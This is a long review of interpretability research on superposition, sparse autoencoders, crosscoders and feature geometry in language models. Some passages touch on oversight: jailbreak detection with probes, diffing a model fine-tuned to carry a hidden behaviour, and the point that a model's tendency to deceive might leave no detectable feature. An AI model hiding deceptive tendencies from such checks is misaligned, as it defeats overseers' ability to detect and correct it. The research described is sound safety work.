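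Induction heads also do more than predict the next token. If a sentence introduces "John and Mary" and ends with John giving something to someone, GPT-2 Small can fill in "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that induction heads pass on some information about the position of the repeated name, but they hadn't identified that information. According to Kissane and colleagues, it is whether the name came before or after "and". When they changed the names and the distances between them but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the heads kept 93% of their effect on the choice of name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the heads kept 43%.

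These results show that heads are polysemantic, but they give less direct evidence that a single unit is spread over several heads. The autoencoders also can't explain why a head attends where it does, because their only input is the head's output.

### Replacing a layer of attention

To separate the units, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each attention layer with a much wider one trained to give the same output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the original 12 in each layer. Each can write along only one direction, and only 64 are active for any token. The paper did the same for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 heads per layer.

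Many of the small heads were induction heads, each specialised for one thing, such as the word "you", last names, abbreviations or Italian. The head for "you" drew almost equally on two of the original induction heads. Other small heads retrieved numbers for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", one head in Llama responded to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

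He and colleagues then traced the small heads in Pythia-160M back to the original ones. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. The paper's main text says only about 25% are spread over several heads, which matches just the last group. These shares also depend on a strict threshold, under which a small head counts as coming from one original head only if that head accounts for at least 90% of it.

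The design also splits induction heads. A head that can copy any token needs many output directions, so if each head in a layer has only one, the layer has to divide the work among many heads. A separate head for "you" therefore doesn't show that the model treats "you" separately. Small heads in the same group also share queries and keys, so they aren't fully independent. Induction depends on two heads working together across layers, but He and colleagues' early attempts to find such pairs among their small heads failed.

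Anthropic had mentioned the idea of a wide replacement layer in January 2024. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported that they had found some interpretable heads this way but couldn't solve the training problems. He and colleagues gave each small head queries and keys as large as the originals, because smaller ones performed much worse. This may have given them an advantage over Anthropic's method, which penalised complexity in both parts of the head.

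Jermyn and colleagues then ran a simpler experiment, training 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer and letting each feature move information by any weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they limited every feature to one head, the model needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They called this a "moderate" update in favour of attention superposition. A mixture of heads has more adjustable weights than a single head, so some improvement was likely even without superposition, but the features limited to one head also looked harder to interpret.

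Many of their induction features used nearly the same mixture of heads and differed only in the information they moved. This fits the idea that a dictionary with one direction per feature splits a broad induction unit into pieces. The groups of features that shared a mixture ranged smoothly from small to large, whereas the researchers had expected two kinds of unit, narrow ones for skip-trigrams and broad ones for copying.

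Neither method fully explains why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to rebuild attention patterns accurately from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features with few active features. In almost every version, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some matched surnames, or syllables starting with C or K, instead of identical tokens, which supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that induction heads can match similar items. In July 2025, a group at Anthropic that included several of the same researchers described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features, on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

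Anthropic posed the problem of superposition in attention, but outside researchers studied it in language models first. Jermyn and colleagues present their own autoencoders on attention outputs as a continuation of earlier work, and their features included the same induction features that work had found.

### Features that span layers

Two layers could each add part of a feature to the residual stream. Neither layer's output would show the feature clearly, but later layers could read the sum. Anthropic calls this cross-layer superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives it as one reason for training autoencoders on the residual stream instead of on one layer's output.

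Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method designed for such features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. With aₗ for the activations of layer l, it computes one list of features f and rebuilds every layer from it:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Each feature therefore has one strength but a separate direction in every layer, given by the matrices Dₗ.

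Jermyn and colleagues used a similar comparison to look for attention features that span layers. They trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer separately. For the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. They considered this significant evidence of cross-layer representations, but features that stay in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10 would explain it more simply. Each would be counted twice across the separate autoencoders and only once in the joint one, which alone would halve the number even if no feature were split between layers.

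A related weakness of standard crosscoders is that they largely fail to find cross-layer features, according to *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper. It reports that only one or two layers, on average, drive a feature's activation, even though the features look evenly spread over layers when judged by the lengths of their directions. The paper proposes a modified crosscoder.

Outsiders mostly followed Anthropic but found new uses for crosscoders. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* applies them to a model with 33 million parameters, to track how features change when fine-tuning adds a hidden behaviour. Its experiments take less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to snapshots from training instead of layers, so researchers can follow a feature as it develops. In January 2024, Anthropic asked outsiders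 for a toy language model that exhibits cross-layer superposition, which would provide a known answer to test these methods against.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

A correct list of features would still not give a correct list of the connections between them. Suppose a layer stores three features, "French", "German" and "computer code", in two dimensions. Their directions have length one and are 120° apart, so each pair has an overlap of −½. A neuron in the next layer should respond equally to French and German and ignore code. To get a weight of 1 from each language, it has to read along

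r = 2(w_French + w_German)

The weight from French is then 2(1 − ½) = 1, and the weight from German is the same. But the weight from code is 2(−½ − ½) = −2. No other direction in two dimensions gives both languages a weight of 1, so the −2 is unavoidable.

The largest of the three weights therefore has no purpose. It does no harm on pure code, because the ReLU turns −2 into zero. But on code with French comments, where both features are fully active, the neuron's input is 1 − 2 = −1, so it doesn't detect the French. Anyone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the network had learned to treat code as evidence against French.

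Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They treated the 2022 toy model as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. The effective weights between features are the entries of WᵀW, so all the off-diagonal entries are interference. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, these make up 9,900 of the 10,000 weights. When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the real weights, on the diagonal, were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

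In that example, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference weights. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, in which the network had to approximate a random set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights then overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights no longer worked. To define the difference, they considered comparing each weight with its counterpart in an ideal network without superposition, or deleting the weight and measuring whether the loss gets worse. Neither method is practical for every connection in a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. They also tested signs of a real weight that are easier to compute, such as its average effect or how often it has any effect. These signs looked more promising when the researchers measured how much of the useful effect was kept, instead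 of how many real weights were kept.

Olah and colleagues think interference weights, which are unwanted connections between features, may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model's circuits. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, were largely an attempt to avoid these weights. Few features are active on any one prompt, so most of the unwanted connections have no effect. Olah and colleagues call their note on the subject very preliminary, and they are not fully convinced by their own suggestion that safety researchers could ignore interference weights.

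### Many circuits in one network

Outside researchers led in calculating how such errors build up over several layers. Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research asked how many small networks, each with its own task, fit inside one large network if only a few of the small ones are active at a time. Their construction gives each small network a random set of directions in the large network's residual stream. It represents each neuron of a small network with many neurons of the large one, which are shared with other small networks, and averages over those neurons to reduce errors. The large network's weights are the sum of the weights for all the small networks.

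When Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected the calculation in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, they found that most of the noise takes a detour. Active circuits leak into inactive ones in one layer, and the leaked signals return to the active circuits in the next. A circuit's activations disappear when it is inactive, but its weights remain, so every circuit in the network adds to the noise. With T circuits of width d in a network of width D, and z of them active, the error in an active circuit at layer l is roughly

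√((l − 1) z T) · d/D

from the second layer onwards. Take 4,000 circuits of width 10 in a network of width 10,000, with five active. The circuits have four times as many neurons in total as the network. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.14 of the signal in the second layer and 0.42 in the tenth. In the first layer, where only the direct leakage counts, it is about 0.06. An experiment with one layer therefore misses the main problem.

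Treating the weights as a sum is also an assumption. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample with two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding a separate weight for each would give 4. They suspect that real networks often share weights in ways that a sum doesn't describe.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected framework by hand-coding weights for many small circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs. The framework worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. Under that condition, the circuits can have more neurons in total than the large network only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. The networks that fit on the researcher's laptop therefore left little room for superposition.

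## Could sparse autoencoders undo superposition in real models?

If researchers knew the directions in which a language model stores its features, they could try to work out which features are active on a given input. Nobody knows these directions in advance, so the largest practical research programme to follow from the toy models used sparse autoencoders to try to learn them from the model's activations.

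### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer that stores features in superposition has more features than dimensions. Standard methods such as principal component analysis find at most one direction per dimension, so they can't find a separate direction for every feature.

Sparsity makes it possible to find more features. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on rays from the origin, one along each feature direction. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* presents the case of two active features as a game. One player shows the other points from three planes in three-dimensional space, and the other has to find the three features. Each feature lies along a line where two of the planes meet.

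A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions by training on a very large number of activations:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The encoder, in the first line, turns the activation into a much longer list z. The second line rebuilds the activation from the columns of D, which form the dictionary and have length one. The penalty λ raises the loss when entries of z are active, so training favours a dictionary that can rebuild each activation from a few columns. If the hypothesis is right, the true feature directions form such a dictionary. Researchers often call the entries of z latents, because it is unclear whether they match the model's features.

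*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a fast approximation to sparse coding. Sparse coding searches for the best z separately for every activation, while the encoder computes z in one step and may get a different answer. The sparsity penalty also makes z too small. Even if the dictionary contains the right direction for the only active feature, minimising (f − z)² + λz gives z = f − λ/2 instead of the true value f. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents.

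### From toy data to Claude 3 Sonnet

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the idea at the AI company Conjecture in late 2022. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a test on artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions. To the researchers' slight surprise, the dictionary closely matched the true features. The match held over almost a tenfold range of penalties, and even with up to eight times as many latents as features. If the penalty was too low, however, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations well and still miss the features.

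Results on a small language model looked different, and there was no list of true features to check them against. Conjecture proposed comparing separately trained dictionaries, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. *[Replication] Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* repeats the toy experiment with public code and mentions two more replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

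In 2023 two groups reported interpretable features in language models. Huben, Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition without labelled data. The other group, at Anthropic, published similar results for a one-layer transformer.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception, and changing a latent's strength changed the model's output in the expected way. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at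 least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Splitting and absorption

Later tests of sparse autoencoders found many failures, which have two possible explanations. The model may store sparse features as directions that the autoencoder fails to recover. Or the theory that models store features this way may be wrong, in which case even a perfect method of this kind would have nothing to recover.

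David Chanin's group traced one failure, called absorption, to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with directions at right angles. On "short", both features are active with strength 1, so using a correct latent for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that absorbs the other feature, and the "starts with S" latent stays off on that word.

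Chanin's group found absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for that specific word carried the first-letter information instead. Deleting the second latent reduced the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. Deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Absorption became more common in larger dictionaries, so adding latents doesn't solve the problem.

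Splitting has a similar cause. Aleksandar Makelov's group generated data with two features in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. A dictionary's size is therefore weak evidence of how many features a model has.

Shi and colleagues point out that absorption can occur without superposition, as in the example with "short". These results therefore count against the decoder but not the theory. Changing how autoencoders are trained can also reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, so it can't rely on specialised latents in the later part. In one comparison, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, but the autoencoder explained two percentage points less of the variance.

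### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Patrick Leask's group tested whether an autoencoder's latents are basic units by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 dictionary columns. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance in the columns, using about four latents for each column. Many of the first autoencoder's latents may therefore be combinations of simpler ones.

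Studies disagree about how much a dictionary's features depend on the random seed used in training. Leask's group trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, and that frequent, clear features are the most stable. By Conjecture's reasoning, dictionaries that disagree can't all be right. But the unstable latents tend to fall within the same small subspaces in every run. Training might be choosing arbitrarily between equally good descriptions, or the model might store something in those subspaces that doesn't divide into single directions, and the disagreement between seeds is consistent with both explanations.

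### Random controls

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that the method also produces interpretable latents in untrained networks. People often see patterns even in random directions. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated a random direction, compared with 80% for a coordinate and 14% for random sets of sentences.

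*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the language model trained but froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values, or barely let it move. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model predict when a latent is active from its description? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can one latent detect a named concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
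| Can editing latents change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned a model's features. Stricter tests do show a difference between trained and untrained networks. On a network trained to predict chess moves, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 on an untrained network. Simple supervised probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the information in the network.

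The same paper tested artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. A third design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them when all features were equally common. When some features were much more common than others, the designs recovered between 7% and 43%. The data were built to fit the theory, so these failures come from the decoder.

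### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to find out which half of the autoencoder fails. They generated activations from up to 10,000 known concepts and left certain combinations out of training. They then tested whether a classifier could detect one concept in the missing combinations.

A solver that searches for the best sparse code for each input was right about 97% of the time at every size when given the true dictionary, so the information was recoverable. The same solver barely improved recovery when given the autoencoder's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong. An older method that alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it too failed with thousands of concepts.

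*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) suggests that the encoder still matters during training. A one-step encoder has difficulty distinguishing a weakly active feature from interference, whereas repeated inference can attribute the activity to one feature and then check whether any remains for another. On artificial data, repeated inference recovered features better than the other methods tested. Removing the interaction between latents made the learned dictionary worse as overlap increased. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder only after training, when the dictionary was already wrong.

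None of this shows that language models resemble the artificial data. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method, which is slower, averaged 95.8%, slightly better than the autoencoder at 94.6% and a probe on the raw activations at 95.6%.

One finding fits a wrong theory better. In a layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that dictionaries of width d leave unexplained follows

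0.186 + 2.708/d^0.317

This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, with a floor of 18.6%. The remainder could include dense activity that no sparse dictionary can capture, and some features appear to be curves rather than directions. But the floor is an extrapolation, and training errors may contribute to it.

### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. The company had already released more than 400 of them for its Gemma 2 models. Producing them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The researchers tried to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained the detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them with others. They expected a few interpretable latents to generalise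 better than a linear probe, which can use every dimension and so might pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the new jailbreaks, scoring above 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single latent was much worse. About 20 latents together did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also lost accuracy on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

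That loss suggests a poor decoder. But Smith and colleagues also considered that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help much. They guessed that there were several causes. The linear probe's success also doesn't fit easily with the artificial experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which linear probes failed on new combinations. However, a new jailbreak may not be a new combination in their sense.

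Other comparisons had similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline. In a test of steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter its output, autoencoder latents scored 0.165 out of 2 and prompting scored 0.894. Part of the failure came from how the latents were chosen, since a later study that chose them with labelled examples came close to a fine-tuned model, though still below prompting. After its own test, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

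### Unknown features and circuits

A linear probe can only detect a concept that someone has already named. An autoencoder helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless set of prompts contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated it from the harmful set seemed to respond to question marks. They removed such differences before training their probes, which helped the probes too. Simpler methods can sometimes find the same flaws.

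Samuel Marks's group used latents to repair a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A person inspected the 67 latents that mattered most in Pythia-70M and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random latents changed nothing. In Gemma-2-2B the same procedure reached only 50%, and a classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 87%.

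Circuit tracing depends more heavily on learned dictionaries. In Pythia-70M, about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Anthropic's attribution graphs use transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. In an 18-layer model, 61% of the influence in these graphs passed only through latents, and the rest passed through error terms that nobody can interpret. Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave a satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

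By late 2026 researchers had settled on a narrower use for sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues recommend them for exploring what a model represents, and recommend supervised methods when the concept is already known. They list Gemma Scope and its successor for Gemma 3 as the main open collections of sparse autoencoders for models above 10 billion parameters.

Some researchers now decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a language model with 67 million parameters. The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as they varied the number allowed from half to four times the usual. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size. This suggests that components split less than latents do, but nobody has reported using the method on much larger models.

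## Are features really sparse directions in activation space?

"Toy Models of Superposition" trains its model on features chosen in advance. Each feature is a single number, the hidden layer adds the features together, most are zero on any given input, and in the main experiments they occur independently. Nobody chose the features of a language model, so each of these assumptions could fail there.

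Elhage and colleagues distinguished two properties of a model's activations. Decomposability means that the activations consist of features that people can understand one at a time. Linearity means that each feature has a direction in activation space. They considered decomposability more important, because without it researchers would have to understand a whole model at once.

### Days of the week in a circle

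In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues questioned whether every feature is a single number. They call a feature made of several numbers reducible if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A position on a circle is irreducible. When its horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, its vertical coordinate has to be zero, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.

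To find such features, they grouped the columns of sparse autoencoder dictionaries by direction and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th on their measure of irreducibility, the years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the months ranked 28th. In all three groups, the rebuilt activations formed a circle in calendar order.

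A ring alone is weak evidence against the toy model, which also arranges features in polygons. The order of the features around the ring is harder to explain with the model. If features are interchangeable and the only aim is to avoid interference between them, every order works equally well, and seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. Twelve items can be arranged in almost 20 million. Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that structure of this kind lies outside the superposition hypothesis and needs a separate theory.

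The circle could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To check, Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

They then edited the circle in the two larger models. From the activations at the word "Monday", they kept the five directions that varied most across prompts and fitted a linear probe from these to a circle, with day α at

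(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

They moved the point from Monday's position to another day's, such as Thursday's, and removed any other trace of Monday by replacing everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, it should now answer "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday". In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation at that word.

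A probe with five coefficients per coordinate can map almost any arrangement of seven points to something close to a circle, so a good fit is weak evidence. But the edit also worked in the plane that the autoencoder had found without using the order of the days. In layer 8 of Mistral, editing in that plane left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, but the probe no longer had an effect.

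It is less clear whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues instead that each day has its own direction from a common centre, which would be easier to fit with the view that features are one-dimensional. It examines natural text that ends in a weekday, where points between two days could reflect either movement around the ring or a shift caused by the preceding words. To separate the two, the researchers ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any shift that all the days share. A shared shift could fill the gaps between days in ordinary text, but it can't explain why every "very early" day moves back, because it would push some days forwards around the ring and others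 backwards.

The defenders of linearity had a ready reply, which Engels and colleagues accept. A circle lies in a flat plane, and the model can still add it to everything else. They rewrite the superposition hypothesis as

x = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. The original hypothesis is the case where every list has one entry. Elhage and colleagues had already set aside an appendix for the view of features as multidimensional manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces. In 2024 Chris Olah argued that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling changes their intensity, however many dimensions each feature has.

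So the circles show that not every feature is one-dimensional, but they don't contradict the idea that features add together. They may also be rare. Engels and colleagues found few multidimensional features that they could interpret, and didn't know why. They suggested that others might have more than two dimensions or that their search might have missed them.

In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to break a line in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and that attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line's width. Sparse features also describe the curve, each active over a short stretch of it. Both descriptions are accurate, but a list of separate features doesn't show that they cover neighbouring ranges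 of the same count.

### Size instead of direction

Addition is harder to give up, and Elhage and colleagues considered what a network might do without it. Their example stores two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, this gives t = 0.352. The first digit shows that x is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining digits give y exactly. If the decoder guesses the middle of the interval for x, the mean squared error is 1/1,200. Keeping one number and guessing the average of the other would give an error of 1/12.

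They doubted that models use such codes much, because a model would have to decode the numbers before most of its layers could use them, and gradient descent would have trouble learning the sharp steps. They estimated that the scheme needs 36 neurons before it beats linear compression in this example.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues found something similar in trained networks in 2024. They trained gated recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it, so one hidden state had to hold every token and its position. In the smallest networks, tokens at different positions used the same directions at different sizes. In simplified form,

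h ≈ Σⱼ λʲ v(tokenⱼ)

With digits as tokens and λ = 1/10, the sequence 3, 5, 2 becomes 0.352, as in Anthropic's example. The network is still adding vectors, but no direction stands for "the second token is 5", and making a token's vector ten times longer moves the token to another position instead of strengthening it. The researchers learned the scale for each position and could use these scales to change individual tokens in the stored sequence.

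This is a counterexample to the claim that networks learn *only* linear features, but a limited one, because the larger networks in the same study did use linear representations. A transformer also has less need for this kind of nonlinear representation, since it keeps separate activations for every position.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposes dropping directions. In a ReLU network, activations that switch on the same neurons form a region called a polytope, and within it the rest of the network acts as a linear function. Moving far enough along any direction crosses into another region, where the direction may have a different effect. One can therefore group activations by region and look for a single meaning in each group. But this gives up decomposability. Twenty on-or-off properties need only twenty directions but can occur in about a million combinations,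 and grouping doesn't reveal what two sunny pictures in different regions have in common.

A more direct way to test whether features add is to compare a model's activations for separate and combined inputs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. If features add, an image model's activations for the first two should roughly sum to its activation for the third.

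### Features that occur together

In the toy model with independent features, every overlap is a source of error. Correlation changes this. Suppose two features share one dimension and point the same way:

h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

x′₁ = x′₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2

If the features are independent and only the first is active, both outputs are wrong by half that feature's value. If they always occur together at equal strength, both outputs are exactly right, though half of each output comes from the other feature. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues saw a version of this in their toy model, which placed correlated features side by side when it had no room to put them at right angles.

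Lucas Prieto and colleagues extended the idea in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of internet text, so the features were known and had realistic correlations. The networks placed words that occur together close to each other. Interference then helped to reconstruct the active words, and the ReLU still removed most false signals. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and some formed rings. Weight decay made this arrangement more common.

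Correlation alone can produce a ring in calendar order. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and is highest for neighbours. The matrix of correlations then has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time. Apart from a pattern in which all the months rise and fall together, the strongest patterns in such a matrix are normally

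cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12)

for month j. A linear network that keeps these two patterns will arrange the months in a circle, even if it never has to add months. That would explain why GPT-2 has circles it can't use. It also limits the evidence from geometry, since a meaningful arrangement may reflect the statistics of the text and say nothing about how the model computes. For that, one needs an intervention like the one on Mistral.

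The theorems about superposition mostly don't account for the possibility that overlap between related features is useful. Liu and Gore's group, for instance, treats overlaps as noise in its explanation of scaling laws. If some overlap is useful, the average overlap no longer measures the error.

Some features aren't sparse either. Every token has a position in the text, so position is always active. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work that found GPT-2 stores position along a helix. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of spatial frequencies in vision, which are all present at once in white noise. Autoencoders trained on language models also learn some latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which could be an artifact of how the autoencoders are trained. In 2025 Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder,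 which learned few dense latents. This suggests that the dense activity comes from the language model itself. The theory of superposition relies on sparsity, so it explains little about such features.

### Is everything a model computes a feature?

Elhage and colleagues chose the toy model's features before training it. For real networks, they considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it would count a mixture of cat and car as a feature. "Anything people can understand" is too narrow, because a model of proteins might learn a structure that nobody has named. They preferred to call a feature a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

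Experiments such as the one on Othello support the claim that models represent some properties as directions. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2024 that researchers had moved from this modest claim to a much stronger one without defending it. The stronger claim, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, is that a model's computation consists entirely of features, so a complete list of them would explain the model.

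A model could follow a rule that no direction in its activation space represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful and accurate, but no line of the program contained that rule. The tendency came from many other rules acting together. An induction head is similar. The activations contain "fox" and "red came before", but no direction needs to represent "continue repeated patterns". That rule is in the weights that match queries with keys, so a list of active features would omit it.

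The stronger claim affects how much interpretability could help with safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing every feature might let researchers show that a model lacks some kind of behaviour. But they recognised that even a complete list would include features for deception, because a model that knows about the world must represent deception to understand it. They suggested showing instead that those features play no part in particular circuits. If Smith is right, a model could have a tendency to deceive without any feature for that tendency, and neither check would find it.

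Smith's argument shows that the strong hypothesis lacks support, not that it is false. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a defender can always say that a missing feature hasn't been found yet.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026 a different group of critics argued that researchers had abandoned individual neurons too soon. In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. Cammarata had helped find one of them, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Its discoverers had thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same form.

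Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a changed architecture but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This conflicts with the toy model, in which the list of features is fixed and a smaller network either packs them more tightly or drops some.

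For language models, the main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Most current language models use gated neurons, whose activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) (u·x)

where x is the neuron's input, g and u are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, with a fixed vector w. Since a can be positive or negative, Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

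As Cammarata says, these percentages depend on judgement. They change with how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into neighbouring meanings "recursive generalization" and doesn't treat it as arbitrary mixing. This account is plausible when someone has watched the neuron develop during training. Without that history, an inventive reader could connect almost any two meanings by a chain of associations, much as the annotators of BERT found patterns in random directions.

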